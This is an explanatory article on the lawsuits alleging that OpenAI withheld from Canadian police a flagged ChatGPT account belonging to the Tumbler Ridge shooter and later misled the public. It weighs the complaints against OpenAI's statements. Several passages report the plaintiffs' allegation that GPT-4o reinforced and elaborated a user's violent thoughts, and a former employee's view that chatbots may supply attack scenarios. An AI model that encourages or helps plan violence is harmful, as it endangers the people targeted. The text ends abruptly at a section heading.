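# The allegation that OpenAI concealed violence-related ChatGPT use before and after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

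## The shooting, the flagged account and the lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old former student of Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in northern British Columbia, Canada, killed eight people and then herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had shut down an account of hers over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Families of the victims are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police, because a report would have revealed how much violence-related conversation takes place on ChatGPT, and that the company later misled the public about what it had done to stop the shooter. OpenAI says the case did not meet its criteria for contacting the police.

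Much of the story is undisputed. OpenAI has acknowledged in writing that it closed the account, did not report the user and later found a second account. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the user looked in June 2025, who decided not to report the user, and why.

### From the flag to the attack

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of the events of June 2025 in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral, meaning a report to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account. It made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Those words describe its referral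 threshold, the test a case must meet before the company reports a user. All the lawsuits depend on this decision to close the account without telling anyone outside the company.

The shooter's messages are known only in outline. Reuters reported in *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) that, according to one of the complaints, the flagged conversations described scenarios of gun violence. The wording of the conversations, including ChatGPT's replies, was still unpublished in late September, when Weichel covered the province's attempt to obtain them in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

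A referral would have gone to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge and already knew the household. Officers had answered several calls about the shooter's mental health, the last in spring 2025. On an earlier visit they had seized guns from the home, and they later returned them to the lawful owner. A warning from OpenAI might have meant more to officers who knew the address, or it might have changed little, since they already had reasons for concern.

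The shooter opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after losing an account for violent use, but it did not detect her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and that it then passed the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when the account was opened. The plaintiffs allege that the shooter used it to continue planning.

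On 10 February the shooter killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the school, where she killed five students aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant before taking her own life. Reports of nine deaths include the shooter. Another 27 people needed treatment for injuries, two of them for gunshot wounds. It was Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989. Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 inhabitants, and the school had 191 students.

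In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a man from Washington State with conspiring in the attack. They allege that he and the shooter discussed preparations in private online messages from November 2025 onwards. The charge is unproven and does not concern OpenAI. The alleged discussions began about five months after OpenAI closed the first account, which is consistent with the company's statement that it saw no imminent plan in June 2025, although a threat can be credible well before anyone has chosen a date.

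### From the leak to the April complaints

Later in February, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated in 2025 whether to alert the police. OpenAI responded that its systems for finding "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities" had flagged the account, but that the case did not meet its internal criteria for a report. Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

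Besides describing the events of June 2025, the letter promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and further work on the criteria for referral. O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had loosened those criteria some months before. They now recognized that a user could pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the newer criteria if it discovered the account today.

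Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala was critically wounded at the school, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI on 9 March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court. The Canadian Press, in *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting* (2026), quoted her allegation that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the shooter's use of ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event. This allegation goes further than anything OpenAI has accepted. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had by then said it considered alerting the police but did not.

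Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the families in California, told Reuters that one victim had first sued in Canada but dropped that suit to bring her claims in California. Reuters did not name the victim, but Gebala is among the California plaintiffs, so the dropped suit is very probably hers.

Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge on 23 April, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, posted the letter online the next day. In it, Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account, the Miami Herald reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman apologizes for not alerting police*. On 28 April the company published a long post about its policies on violence, and the families sued the next day.

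The seven suits filed on 29 April 2026 (the April complaints) are separate cases in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs include relatives of people who died at the school, and Gebala, who survived three gunshot wounds. Her case is *M.G. v. Altman*, No. 3:26-cv-03704; federal courts identify children only by their initials. The defendants are OpenAI and Altman. The claims include wrongful death, negligence, failure to warn the authorities, supplying a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. The plaintiffs want unspecified damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to overhaul its safety practices and adopt mandatory rules for referral.

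That list contains two different accusations. The first, which covers the alleged concealment, is that people at OpenAI knew of a danger and kept it from the police. The second is about the product. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes Gebala's lawyers as writing that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model they say the shooter used, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". A jury could believe either accusation without the other. Proof that GPT-4o was badly designed, for example, would not show why OpenAI's leaders kept quiet.

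According to Reuters, the April complaints appear to be the first in the United States to allege that ChatGPT played a role in a mass shooting. Other plaintiffs had already sued OpenAI over suicides and, in at least one case, a murder-suicide. The company has denied those claims.

### From seven suits to forty-one

Edelson said in April that he planned another two dozen suits within weeks. The next thirty came on 2 September, from students and staff who were at the school during the attack. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, wrote that they accuse the company of putting its public image before public safety. They want punitive and compensatory damages. They also want all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to inform the police, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). The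 seven suits from April bring the total to 37, according to Global News in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He promised the plaintiffs his government's full support and said the province intended to join the litigation.

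On 21 September British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that the province had filed its own suit in the San Francisco court. The province's lawyers allege, as the families do, that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," they wrote. Sharma said the province sued in an American court because OpenAI had made its decision in the United States. Officials have said that any money the province wins will go to the community, including towards a new school.

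By 19 November the total had reached 41, and the plaintiffs included the local school district, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The increase shows that more people and public bodies are seeking redress. It adds much less to what is known about what happened inside OpenAI, because the later plaintiffs make the same central allegation about the same decision and are still asking for the documents that would test it.

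### How to read a complaint

A civil complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. It sets out what the plaintiff alleges the defendant did, the legal claims that follow, and what the plaintiff wants the court to order. It gives only the plaintiff's account, written before either side has had to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. However, a lawyer who signs a complaint in an American federal court certifies that its factual allegations have evidence behind them, or are likely to have it after further investigation.

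Plaintiffs use the phrase "on information and belief" for facts they believe but do not know at first hand, often because any proof is in the defendant's own files. Nobody from Tumbler Ridge was present when OpenAI's staff discussed the account, and the families rely at least partly on press reports for what happened there. Reuters noted that one of the April complaints cites the *Journal*'s article on the internal discussions. Where that complaint agrees with the article about what the safety staff recommended, it can't be counted as independent confirmation.

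No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases before the parties exchange evidence and go to trial. To decide whether a complaint states a valid legal claim, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. If OpenAI lost on that point, the court would still not have decided whether the facts are true. A defendant who files a motion to dismiss can usually wait for the ruling before answering the complaint point by point, so readers looking for OpenAI's admissions have to consult its letters and public statements.

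### What OpenAI concedes and what it disputes

In those statements, OpenAI concedes that its automated system flagged the account in June 2025, that people then reviewed it for possible referral, and that the company closed it without telling the police. It also concedes that the shooter had a second account, which its detection system failed to catch. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police, and O'Leary has said that the company would make a referral today on the same facts.

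This last concession is narrower than it may sound. To say that a case would meet a newer and looser standard is compatible with saying that it fell short of the old one, and OpenAI says both. It has not conceded that anyone broke the rules in force in June 2025, or that the reason it gives for its silence is untrue. The main disagreements are these:

| Point in dispute | The plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's position |
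|---|---|---|
| How serious the threat looked in June 2025 | Safety staff judged it credible and imminent and recommended telling the police | The company saw no "credible and imminent planning" |
| Who made the decision | Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff | O’Leary attributed the decision to "OpenAI" and named nobody |
| Why the police heard nothing | A report would have exposed the volume of violent conversation on ChatGPT and endangered a stock-market listing | The case did not meet the referral threshold |
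| What closing the account amounted to | A deactivation, meaning the closing of one account, which left the shooter free to return | A ban, which the shooter evaded with a second account |
| ChatGPT's part in the attack | A defective product encouraged the shooter's violent thinking and helped with planning | The company has "zero tolerance" for such use and trains its models to refuse requests that would enable violence |
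| Whether the law required a warning | OpenAI had a duty to act on what its reviewers found | Neither OpenAI nor Altman had such a duty |

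## What the April complaints say about why police were not told

The plaintiffs say OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because they were thinking about many users, not only the shooter. In *M.G. v. Altman*, Gebala's lawyers argue that reporting one dangerous user to the RCMP would have committed the company to reporting others, and that those reports would in time have shown the public how often OpenAI identifies its own users as threats. On this account, the leaders did not misread the shooter's conversations, and their reason for keeping quiet had nothing to do with how dangerous she was.

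The lawyers allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police about a user, and that the company's leaders refused because they foresaw what a first report would lead to. By their account, it would set a precedent, making it hard for the company to justify silence the next time its staff reached the same view of somebody else. OpenAI would then have to report every similar case, and there were so many that it would need a dedicated team to make the referrals. The public would learn how often ChatGPT users look like threats, and the company would suffer for it. On the day of the filing, Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication, summarized the claim as OpenAI wanting to avoid contacting the police each time it spotted a user planning violence.

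Some parts of this account have much better support than others:

| Part of the allegation | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Safety staff urged a report and leaders refused | *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. OpenAI confirms only that people reviewed the account for referral and that it made none |
| A report about the shooter would have set a precedent | Inference about how the leaders reasoned |
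| The precedent would have forced a report in every similar case | Inference about how OpenAI would have had to behave afterwards |
| The caseload would have needed a dedicated team | Inference, which depends on how many similar cases there were |
| The public would have learned how often OpenAI identifies users as threats | Inference about how a private number would become public |
| A listing near $1 trillion was at stake | Press reports and company statements, mostly from 2026. The link to June 2025 is inference |
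| Altman had his own position to protect | His dismissal in 2023 is a matter of record. Its influence on the June 2025 decision is inference |

Most of these inferences concern what executives were thinking, so in substance the plaintiffs are pleading on information and belief, whether or not a given sentence says so. Before the April suits, the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, published a post titled *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. In it, the firm called on OpenAI to "come clean about what it knew in June", which suggests that the firm did not yet have inside evidence.

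### Would one report have revealed the total?

A report to the police is normally confidential. The RCMP would have learned about one user in a small town, but not how many other people OpenAI had flagged. If officers had acted on the report and the story had come out, the public would have learned of only one case, and might well have praised OpenAI for reporting it.

Even a large number of reports to police would not make the total public. ChatGPT has users all over the world, so the reports would go to many police forces, each of which would see only its own share, and only OpenAI would have the full count. The plaintiffs' argument therefore depends on the total getting out some other way. Employees could talk to reporters, as they did about this case, prosecutors could mention tip-offs in court papers, and legislators could demand figures. These routes are realistic but slow, and an executive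 whose only aim in June 2025 was to keep the total secret could have reported the shooter and still kept it secret.

The allegation therefore depends on the precedent. If one report would not have led to many, the leaders had no reason to fear it.

Companies often reason from one case to the next, since a decision on a borderline case in a large organisation also shapes how colleagues treat later ones. OpenAI's explanation of its rules is consistent with this. When O'Leary explained why the company would now refer the shooter's account, she cited a change in the criteria for all users and did not present the account as an exception.

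OpenAI might also have feared setting a precedent because of legal liability. Suppose it had reported the shooter but not a similar user who later killed someone. The victims' lawyers would ask why it had reported one and not the other. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer a high threshold that it could apply consistently. This is probably the most plausible version of the plaintiffs' argument, because it depends on a normal fear of being sued rather than a conspiracy.

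However, OpenAI already had a referral threshold in June 2025, so it had accepted that it would report users who met it. Reporting the shooter would have set a new precedent only if her case fell below the threshold OpenAI had been applying. This is a problem for the plaintiffs, because they also allege that safety staff found a credible and imminent threat. According to the Gebala complaint, as quoted by Bond, the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". If that is right, her case met the threshold, and reporting it would have been a routine use of existing policy.

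The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI had the threshold on paper but hardly ever acted on it, so reporting even a clear case would have set a precedent. OpenAI's records could show whether this is true. The argument fails if the company had already reported dozens of users before June 2025, since the precedent would already have existed, but it becomes much stronger if the company had reported almost nobody.

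### Which cases count as similar

The size of the feared caseload depends on which cases count as "similar". According to the Gebala complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The total might be very large if it included every account with that label, but the plaintiffs do not need to claim that OpenAI should have reported them all. They allege that the company ignored the judgement of trained reviewers. On that view, the similar cases are those in which reviewers had read the conversations and recommended going to the police.

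That group could be small, and a few dozen cases a year would not require a new department and would hardly frighten investors. If it is large, the plaintiffs' account of the motive is more believable, and OpenAI's conduct looks worse because the company would have kept quiet about many people its own staff considered dangerous.

The prediction about a dedicated team matters less than it first appears, because OpenAI already employed people to do much of this work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department, both of which report to him, "define standards and processes for when to report cases to law enforcement". More referrals would have meant more staff and expense, but a company can hire investigators without announcing how many threats they find.

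OpenAI later loosened its referral criteria, which meant accepting something close to the larger caseload it had allegedly been determined to avoid. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI made the change on its own initiative in the summer or autumn of 2025, it did so within months of allegedly sacrificing public safety to keep its caseload down. The change is weaker evidence of the company's earlier attitude if it acted under outside pressure.

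Whatever the date, OpenAI evidently did not go back and refer the shooter's account under the new rule, since the police heard nothing until after the attack. The plaintiffs could present this as more concealment, but it could as easily be neglect, because a company that changes its criteria for new cases may not think to reopen old ones.

### Reluctance and concealment

Much of the plaintiffs' argument would still hold if nobody at OpenAI had wanted to hide anything. Executives might dislike a precedent because referrals take staff time or because they worry about users' privacy. The claim of concealment depends on the further allegation that the leaders refused a report because they did not want the public to know the numbers.

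An email in which an executive complained that the company could not possibly report every such user would support the claim about precedent, but it would not show an intention to conceal. To show that intention, the plaintiffs need a document or testimony showing that someone considered how the numbers would look to outsiders. No such document has become public. Kwon told Bond that it is "completely untrue" that political or public relations factors affect these decisions. This is a company statement made during litigation, so it does not settle much.

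Other explanations are unflattering to OpenAI but involve no plan to conceal. Brumfiel reported that Tim Marple, a former member of the company's investigations staff, attributes its behaviour to "incompetence and greed". Greed is compatible with the plaintiffs' theory, but incompetence is a competing explanation, because people who fail to grasp a warning are not hiding it.

Any internal discussion of the numbers would be in OpenAI's own files. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported that the company wants the cases heard in British Columbia, partly because the witnesses and records are there. That is a reasonable description of the police, medical and school records, but not of the evidence about motive, which would come from executives and messages at a company based in San Francisco.

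### The listing, as it stood in June 2025

Gebala's lawyers say that OpenAI's leaders were protecting the company's first sale of shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Their description of the listing was fair when they filed in April 2026. Two days before the suits, Roytburg (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI's for-profit business was worth almost $1 trillion and could go public late that year. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, declined to give a timeline in an April interview but said the company was "acting with the good hygiene of a public company". By early June, OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing with the American securities regulator.

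An initial public offering (IPO) was a much vaguer prospect on 28 May 2025, months before the lawsuits, when Friar spoke at a technology conference in Dublin. She was discussing OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company meant to balance shareholders' returns against social goals. She said the new structure "gets us to an IPO-able event ... if and when we want to". She then asked the audience not to report that she had said OpenAI would go public: "I did not. I said it could happen" (Business Today 2025, citing Reuters).

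OpenAI did not complete the conversion until 28 October 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI converts to public benefit corporation, clearing way for future IPO* (2025), about four months after it closed the shooter's account. The Standard's *OpenAI CFO says new structure opens door to potential future IPO* noted that OpenAI had scaled back its plan in May so that its nonprofit parent would keep control. A March 2025 funding round had valued OpenAI at $300 billion, less than a third of the figure in the complaint.

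The plaintiffs therefore can't assume that plans for a listing were as advanced in June 2025 as they were in April 2026. They can point out that the finance chief was publicly discussing a possible listing within about a month of the decision, but that does not show that anyone had a date, a price or an offering to protect.

The plaintiffs could have alleged a motive that fits the dates better. In June 2025 OpenAI was trying to complete a conversion that would let it raise more capital, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block it. A story about users planning attacks with ChatGPT would have been unwelcome then, whether or not OpenAI ever went public. But almost every company that is raising money wants to avoid bad publicity, so the plaintiffs would still have to show that somebody thought about the money when the shooter's account came up for review.

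OpenAI's later handling of the listing is only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing while Altman spoke of the risks of AI (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and he told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The delays suggest that Altman was not desperate to list soon, but if Dina's report is right, he cared a good deal about the price, which a scandal would damage.

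### Altman's own position

The complaint also gives Altman a personal motive, based on his position after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A chief executive who has already lost the job once may have more reason than most to fear a scandal.

The same history could have pushed Altman towards disclosure instead. The board's stated objection was a lack of candour, and the discovery of a hidden warning about a future killer could have revived it. By June 2025 he had also been back in charge for 19 months. Some evidence also suggests that he did not personally want a listing. In an article on why Altman was not excited about running a public company, Fortune quoted him as saying, "It's wonderful to be a private company." However, he also said that OpenAI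 needed "lots of capital", and bad publicity could deter private investors too.

All of this matters only if Altman took part in the decision. In paragraph 65 of the complaint, Gebala's lawyers acknowledge that they have not yet identified the leaders who made it, though they name Altman elsewhere in the complaint. Plaintiffs may do both at an early stage, but the admission limits what readers can conclude from the document. If Altman first heard of the account after the shooting, worries about his job can't explain OpenAI's silence eight months earlier.

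The September complaints give a different version, in which the global affairs team made the decision and Altman ratified it. The lawyers plead this on information and belief, and OpenAI denies that the team's head was involved. Jay Edelson told Bond that the concern was the political and public relations fallout "if this becomes public". That fear does not depend on a precedent or a caseload, so this version avoids some of the difficulties above. But it leaves unclear why news that OpenAI had warned the police about a possible gunman would have alarmed anyone in public relations.

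### The comparison with the Ford Pinto

Gebala's lawyers compare OpenAI's conduct with Ford's over the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. The case is notorious because of a 1973 analysis in which Ford weighed the cost of a safety modification, $11 a vehicle, against a sum of money for each death and injury it would prevent, and concluded that the benefits did not justify the cost. Ford wrote the analysis for federal regulators, about rollover fires across the whole industry, but it is popularly remembered as the document in which the company decided to let Pinto drivers burn.

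The comparison works in some respects. Ford's precaution would have cost only $11 a car, and OpenAI's would have taken only a telephone call. In both cases, the decision-makers did not know the people at risk and could think of them as a probability. But a defective fuel tank will predictably burn some of the people who drive the car, whereas a user who describes violence may never act. The plaintiffs also have no equivalent of the Ford analysis. The comparison can show a jury what kind of wrong they are alleging, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's leaders committed that wrong.

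The lawyers seem less certain on this point in the September complaints, where they write that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation" or, if it did, that OpenAI treated it as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). Only the second possibility resembles the Pinto case as people remember it, because leaders who never considered the danger were careless, perhaps grossly so, but did not trade lives for reputation.

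A cold calculation would also have had to include the chance that the user would kill people and that the company's silence would become known. Both happened, and the result has harmed OpenAI far more than a referral could have. The plaintiffs can answer that the leaders expected each flagged user to do no harm, and they would have been right about most of them. People who reason this way may ignore a small chance of disaster for a long time. This makes the alleged calculation psychologically believable, but also hard to distinguish from ordinary complacency.

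### Silence after the attack

After 10 February 2026, OpenAI's leaders had a more obvious reason to say little, because anyone responsible for the June 2025 decision would have wanted to limit the blame. That motive doesn't depend on any theory about precedents. The listing was also much closer by then, since OpenAI filed its confidential papers within four months of the attack.

There is some evidence that OpenAI was silent in those first days. It met British Columbia government officials the day after the shooting and did not mention that it had known of worrying conversations, according to a provincial statement reported by The Post Millennial. The following day, it asked its contact in the provincial government to help it reach the RCMP. The delay therefore lasted about a day, and it may have an innocent explanation. The people at the meeting may not have known about the account, or nobody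 at OpenAI may yet have matched the shooter's name to it. The public did not learn about the conversations until the *Journal*'s article later that month, but a company may also have good reasons for not announcing evidence during a police investigation.

Even if OpenAI did keep quiet in February 2026 to protect itself, that would not explain why it did not call the police in June 2025. Its staff could have honestly misjudged the shooter and later been ashamed of the mistake. The plaintiffs' strongest financial evidence, the listing near $1 trillion, dates from after the attack, at least eight months after OpenAI decided not to call the police.

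## What OpenAI employees have said and who is alleged to have decided

Almost everything the public knows about the debate inside OpenAI in June 2025 comes from one article, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). The article relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter". They said that the shooter had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days, and that her messages alarmed staff after an automated system flagged them. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

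The *Journal* did not report what the leaders told those employees in June 2025. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the paper eight months later that the account had not met the criteria for a referral, but the leaders may not have given employees that reason at the time. The article does not name the leaders or mention Altman. It also cites no source for the claim that publicity, the number of similar cases or a stock-market listing affected the decision. The plaintiffs' lawyers added that part of the allegation later.

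A leak like this is fairly good evidence that staff disagreed. OpenAI told the paper that it had considered alerting the police, which usually means somebody argued for it. The leak is weaker evidence of how strongly they argued. The sources may only have heard about the debate from colleagues. They were also talking just after a massacre, when employees who had wanted to call the police had more reason to speak up than those who had opposed it. An employee who only said in June that the messages were worrying could honestly remember, in February, having called for action.

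The *Journal* published a second article on 2 May 2026, three days after the April suits. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) gives its title as *OpenAI Employees Raise Alarms Over ChatGPT Violence Reporting Failures* and describes internal dissent over how the company handled violent threats. The discontent therefore seems to have gone beyond one account. This makes it more believable that some staff objected in June 2025, but doesn't identify who overruled them.

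### How the account reached human reviewers

The employees who debated the shooter's account were working with a new system. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier shot himself outside a Las Vegas hotel in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosives, which the gunfire set off. After the police identified him, an OpenAI investigator checked whether he had used ChatGPT. Five days before the explosion, he had asked it how much of one explosive he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. The New York Times reported this in an article that The Star republished as *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026).

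After the explosion, OpenAI created AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging platform where staff see worrying activity by ChatGPT users. An automated system raises an alert when a user's activity seems to be growing more alarming. The system flagged the shooter in June 2025, when the channel was less than six months old. Staff would have had few earlier alerts to compare with the one about her, so some of their disagreement may have come from inexperience.

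OpenAI's descriptions of the process do not make clear who had the authority to call the police. The company told the *Journal* that it sends conversations in which users express an intent to harm to human reviewers, who can refer them to law enforcement. Taken literally, this means a reviewer who thought the shooter was dangerous could have made the referral. However, the *Journal*'s sources described employees who had to urge their leaders to act. Managers may have had to approve every referral, or they may have decided only disputed cases. The difference matters because it would be much less unusual for a manager who routinely approves referrals to refuse one than for an executive from another department to step in.

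A dozen people could easily disagree about such a case. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post published the day before the April suits, that people may talk about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, told the New York Times that judging a threat takes research into where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms and whether they have the means to carry out an attack.

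Such research might have turned up a good deal about the shooter. Besides the police visits to her home, the *Journal* described photographs of her at a gun range, her claim to have made a bullet cartridge with a 3-D printer, and a game she built on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. The *Journal* did not say how much of this was online in June 2025 or whether anyone at OpenAI looked for it. If the reviewers read only the ChatGPT conversations, those for and against calling the police were both judging her on only part of the available evidence.

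### From a dozen employees to two reviewers

The number of employees OpenAI's leaders allegedly overruled has changed several times. At first the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, described the debate much as the *Journal* had. In a post the week the story broke, the firm wrote that roughly a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and that "some of them" wanted to contact Canadian police.

By the end of April, Gebala's lawyers were giving a stronger account. They wrote in *M.G. v. Altman* of "multiple" reviewers, and of twelve employees whom the company overruled. The number twelve probably comes from the *Journal*, which reported that "about a dozen" people took part in the debate. If only some of them urged a report, the leaders can't have overruled all twelve. That would matter to a jury, because executives who chose between two groups of colleagues would look much less reckless than executives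 who rejected the unanimous advice of twelve.

In November McIntyre reported a much smaller number. She wrote that the plaintiffs claim two employees who reviewed the account believed the shooter posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

| When | Whose account | Who wanted to tell the police |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources | Some of about a dozen employees |
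| February 2026 | Edelson, citing the *Journal* | Some of roughly a dozen employees |
| April 2026 | Gebala's lawyers | "Multiple" reviewers, with twelve employees overruled |
| September 2026 | Lawyers for the thirty new plaintiffs | The Intelligence and Investigations team |
| November 2026 | The plaintiffs, as McIntyre reports | Two employees who reviewed the account |

McIntyre did not explain the change, but the numbers may be compatible. Two people could have read the shooter's conversations closely and written the recommendation, and about ten more could have joined the debate afterwards, some on each side. In that case, "multiple" and "some" would both be accurate, and only the claim that twelve employees were overruled would be wrong. Two may also be a minimum that counts only the people the lawyers can identify.

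Lawyers seldom reduce a number that helps their case without a reason, so the smaller figure may reflect better information, perhaps from someone who was there. It is probably closer to the truth than twelve. It also hurts the plaintiffs' case less than it might seem to, because two trained reviewers who had read the messages could have understood the danger better than ten colleagues who had read a summary. We don't know whether anyone else read the same messages and disagreed, which matters more than the number.

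According to McIntyre's summary, the two reviewers found the threat credible, but she does not mention whether they also thought it imminent. OpenAI says a referral required a threat to be both, so the reviewers could have recommended calling the police while accepting that the case did not meet the company's rule.

British Columbia's lawsuit claims that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. The province cited the whistleblowers who had spoken to the *Journal* for this claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The lawsuit is therefore not a second source for the debate. The *Journal*'s February article does not mention Altman, so the province needs some other basis for naming him.

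The complaints also differ on a smaller detail, the label the automated system gave the account. In the April complaint, as Bond quoted it, the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, quotes the phrase in the September complaints as "gun violence activity and attack planning". The added word "attack" makes a broad category sound more like a finding that this user was preparing an attack. Either label would show why the account reached the reviewers, but not what they concluded after reading it.

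### Tim Marple's explanation

OpenAI told the New York Times that it worried about reporting incidents to the police that might turn out to be nothing, since a police interrogation can be distressing. Tim Marple, the former member of OpenAI's investigations staff who has accused the company of incompetence and greed, told the paper that it was also reluctant to volunteer evidence that could make its technology look bad. He said a report forces OpenAI to share information about "how their product is potentially exacerbating the threat environment". For instance, when a user discusses a mass shooting, the chatbot might be supplying scenarios that would help an attacker, according to The Star.

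Unlike the motive in the April complaints, this one doesn't depend on a precedent or a large caseload, because even one bad reply from ChatGPT could embarrass the company if a police officer read it. This motive also fits the plaintiffs' other accusation, that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter's violent thinking.

Still, Marple's explanation has its own problems. It applies to this case only if ChatGPT's replies to the shooter were embarrassing, and those replies have not been published. OpenAI could also have given the RCMP the shooter's name and a summary of her messages without volunteering ChatGPT's replies, although the police might have asked for them later.

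OpenAI's conduct after the Las Vegas explosion can support either side. The company gave the local police the driver's chat records, and officials then announced that it was the first time anyone had used ChatGPT to build a bomb on American soil. OpenAI was evidently willing to hand over damaging material. However, the driver was dead, and investigators had good reason to look for his records anyway. A company can stay silent much more easily about a living user whom the police have not asked about. The episode would also have reminded OpenAI's leaders, months before June 2025, how such disclosures look in the news.

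Marple's statement is limited as evidence about the June 2025 decision. Bond dates his time on OpenAI's investigations team to 2024, before AutoInvestigator existed and well before anyone flagged the shooter. He could testify about how his colleagues and managers discussed referrals while he was there, but not about what anyone said regarding this account, since an American court would normally expect a witness to facts to have personal knowledge of them. His remark is best read as an informed opinion about an incentive the company has, and many companies disclose embarrassing facts despite having an incentive to hide them.

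Marple also has a cause to advance. He now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, and he wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies report suspicious activity, much as banks must report suspicious payments. A story in which a company hides threats for its own benefit helps his argument for such a law, though that doesn't make him wrong about OpenAI.

His most useful evidence may be his statement that, during his time at OpenAI, the investigations team mainly informed law enforcement about child-exploitation material, as federal law requires. If so, voluntary reports about violence were probably uncommon in 2024. That lends some support to the idea that OpenAI had a referral threshold for violence but rarely acted on it, in which case reporting the shooter really might have set a precedent. But "mainly" allows for some violence cases, and the company built its new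 alert channel after the period he described.

Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should decide whether a threat is credible. The facts of this case partly support that view, because the RCMP knew about the guns and the mental-health calls and OpenAI's reviewers may not have. Zadig opposes a legal duty to report, which might turn technology companies into agents of the government and make their investigations unconstitutional searches. Yet he too said that a company that learns of such content has an ethical obligation to act, since it can't know what is happening "behind the keyboard". Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police.

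The article containing Marple's criticism also reports that in October 2025, four months after the decision about the shooter, OpenAI let a member of its investigations team describe the alert system to the New York Times on condition of anonymity. A company trying to hide that it finds dangerous users would probably not have allowed that interview, though OpenAI could still have wanted to hide how many it finds.

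### The allegation against Chris Lehane

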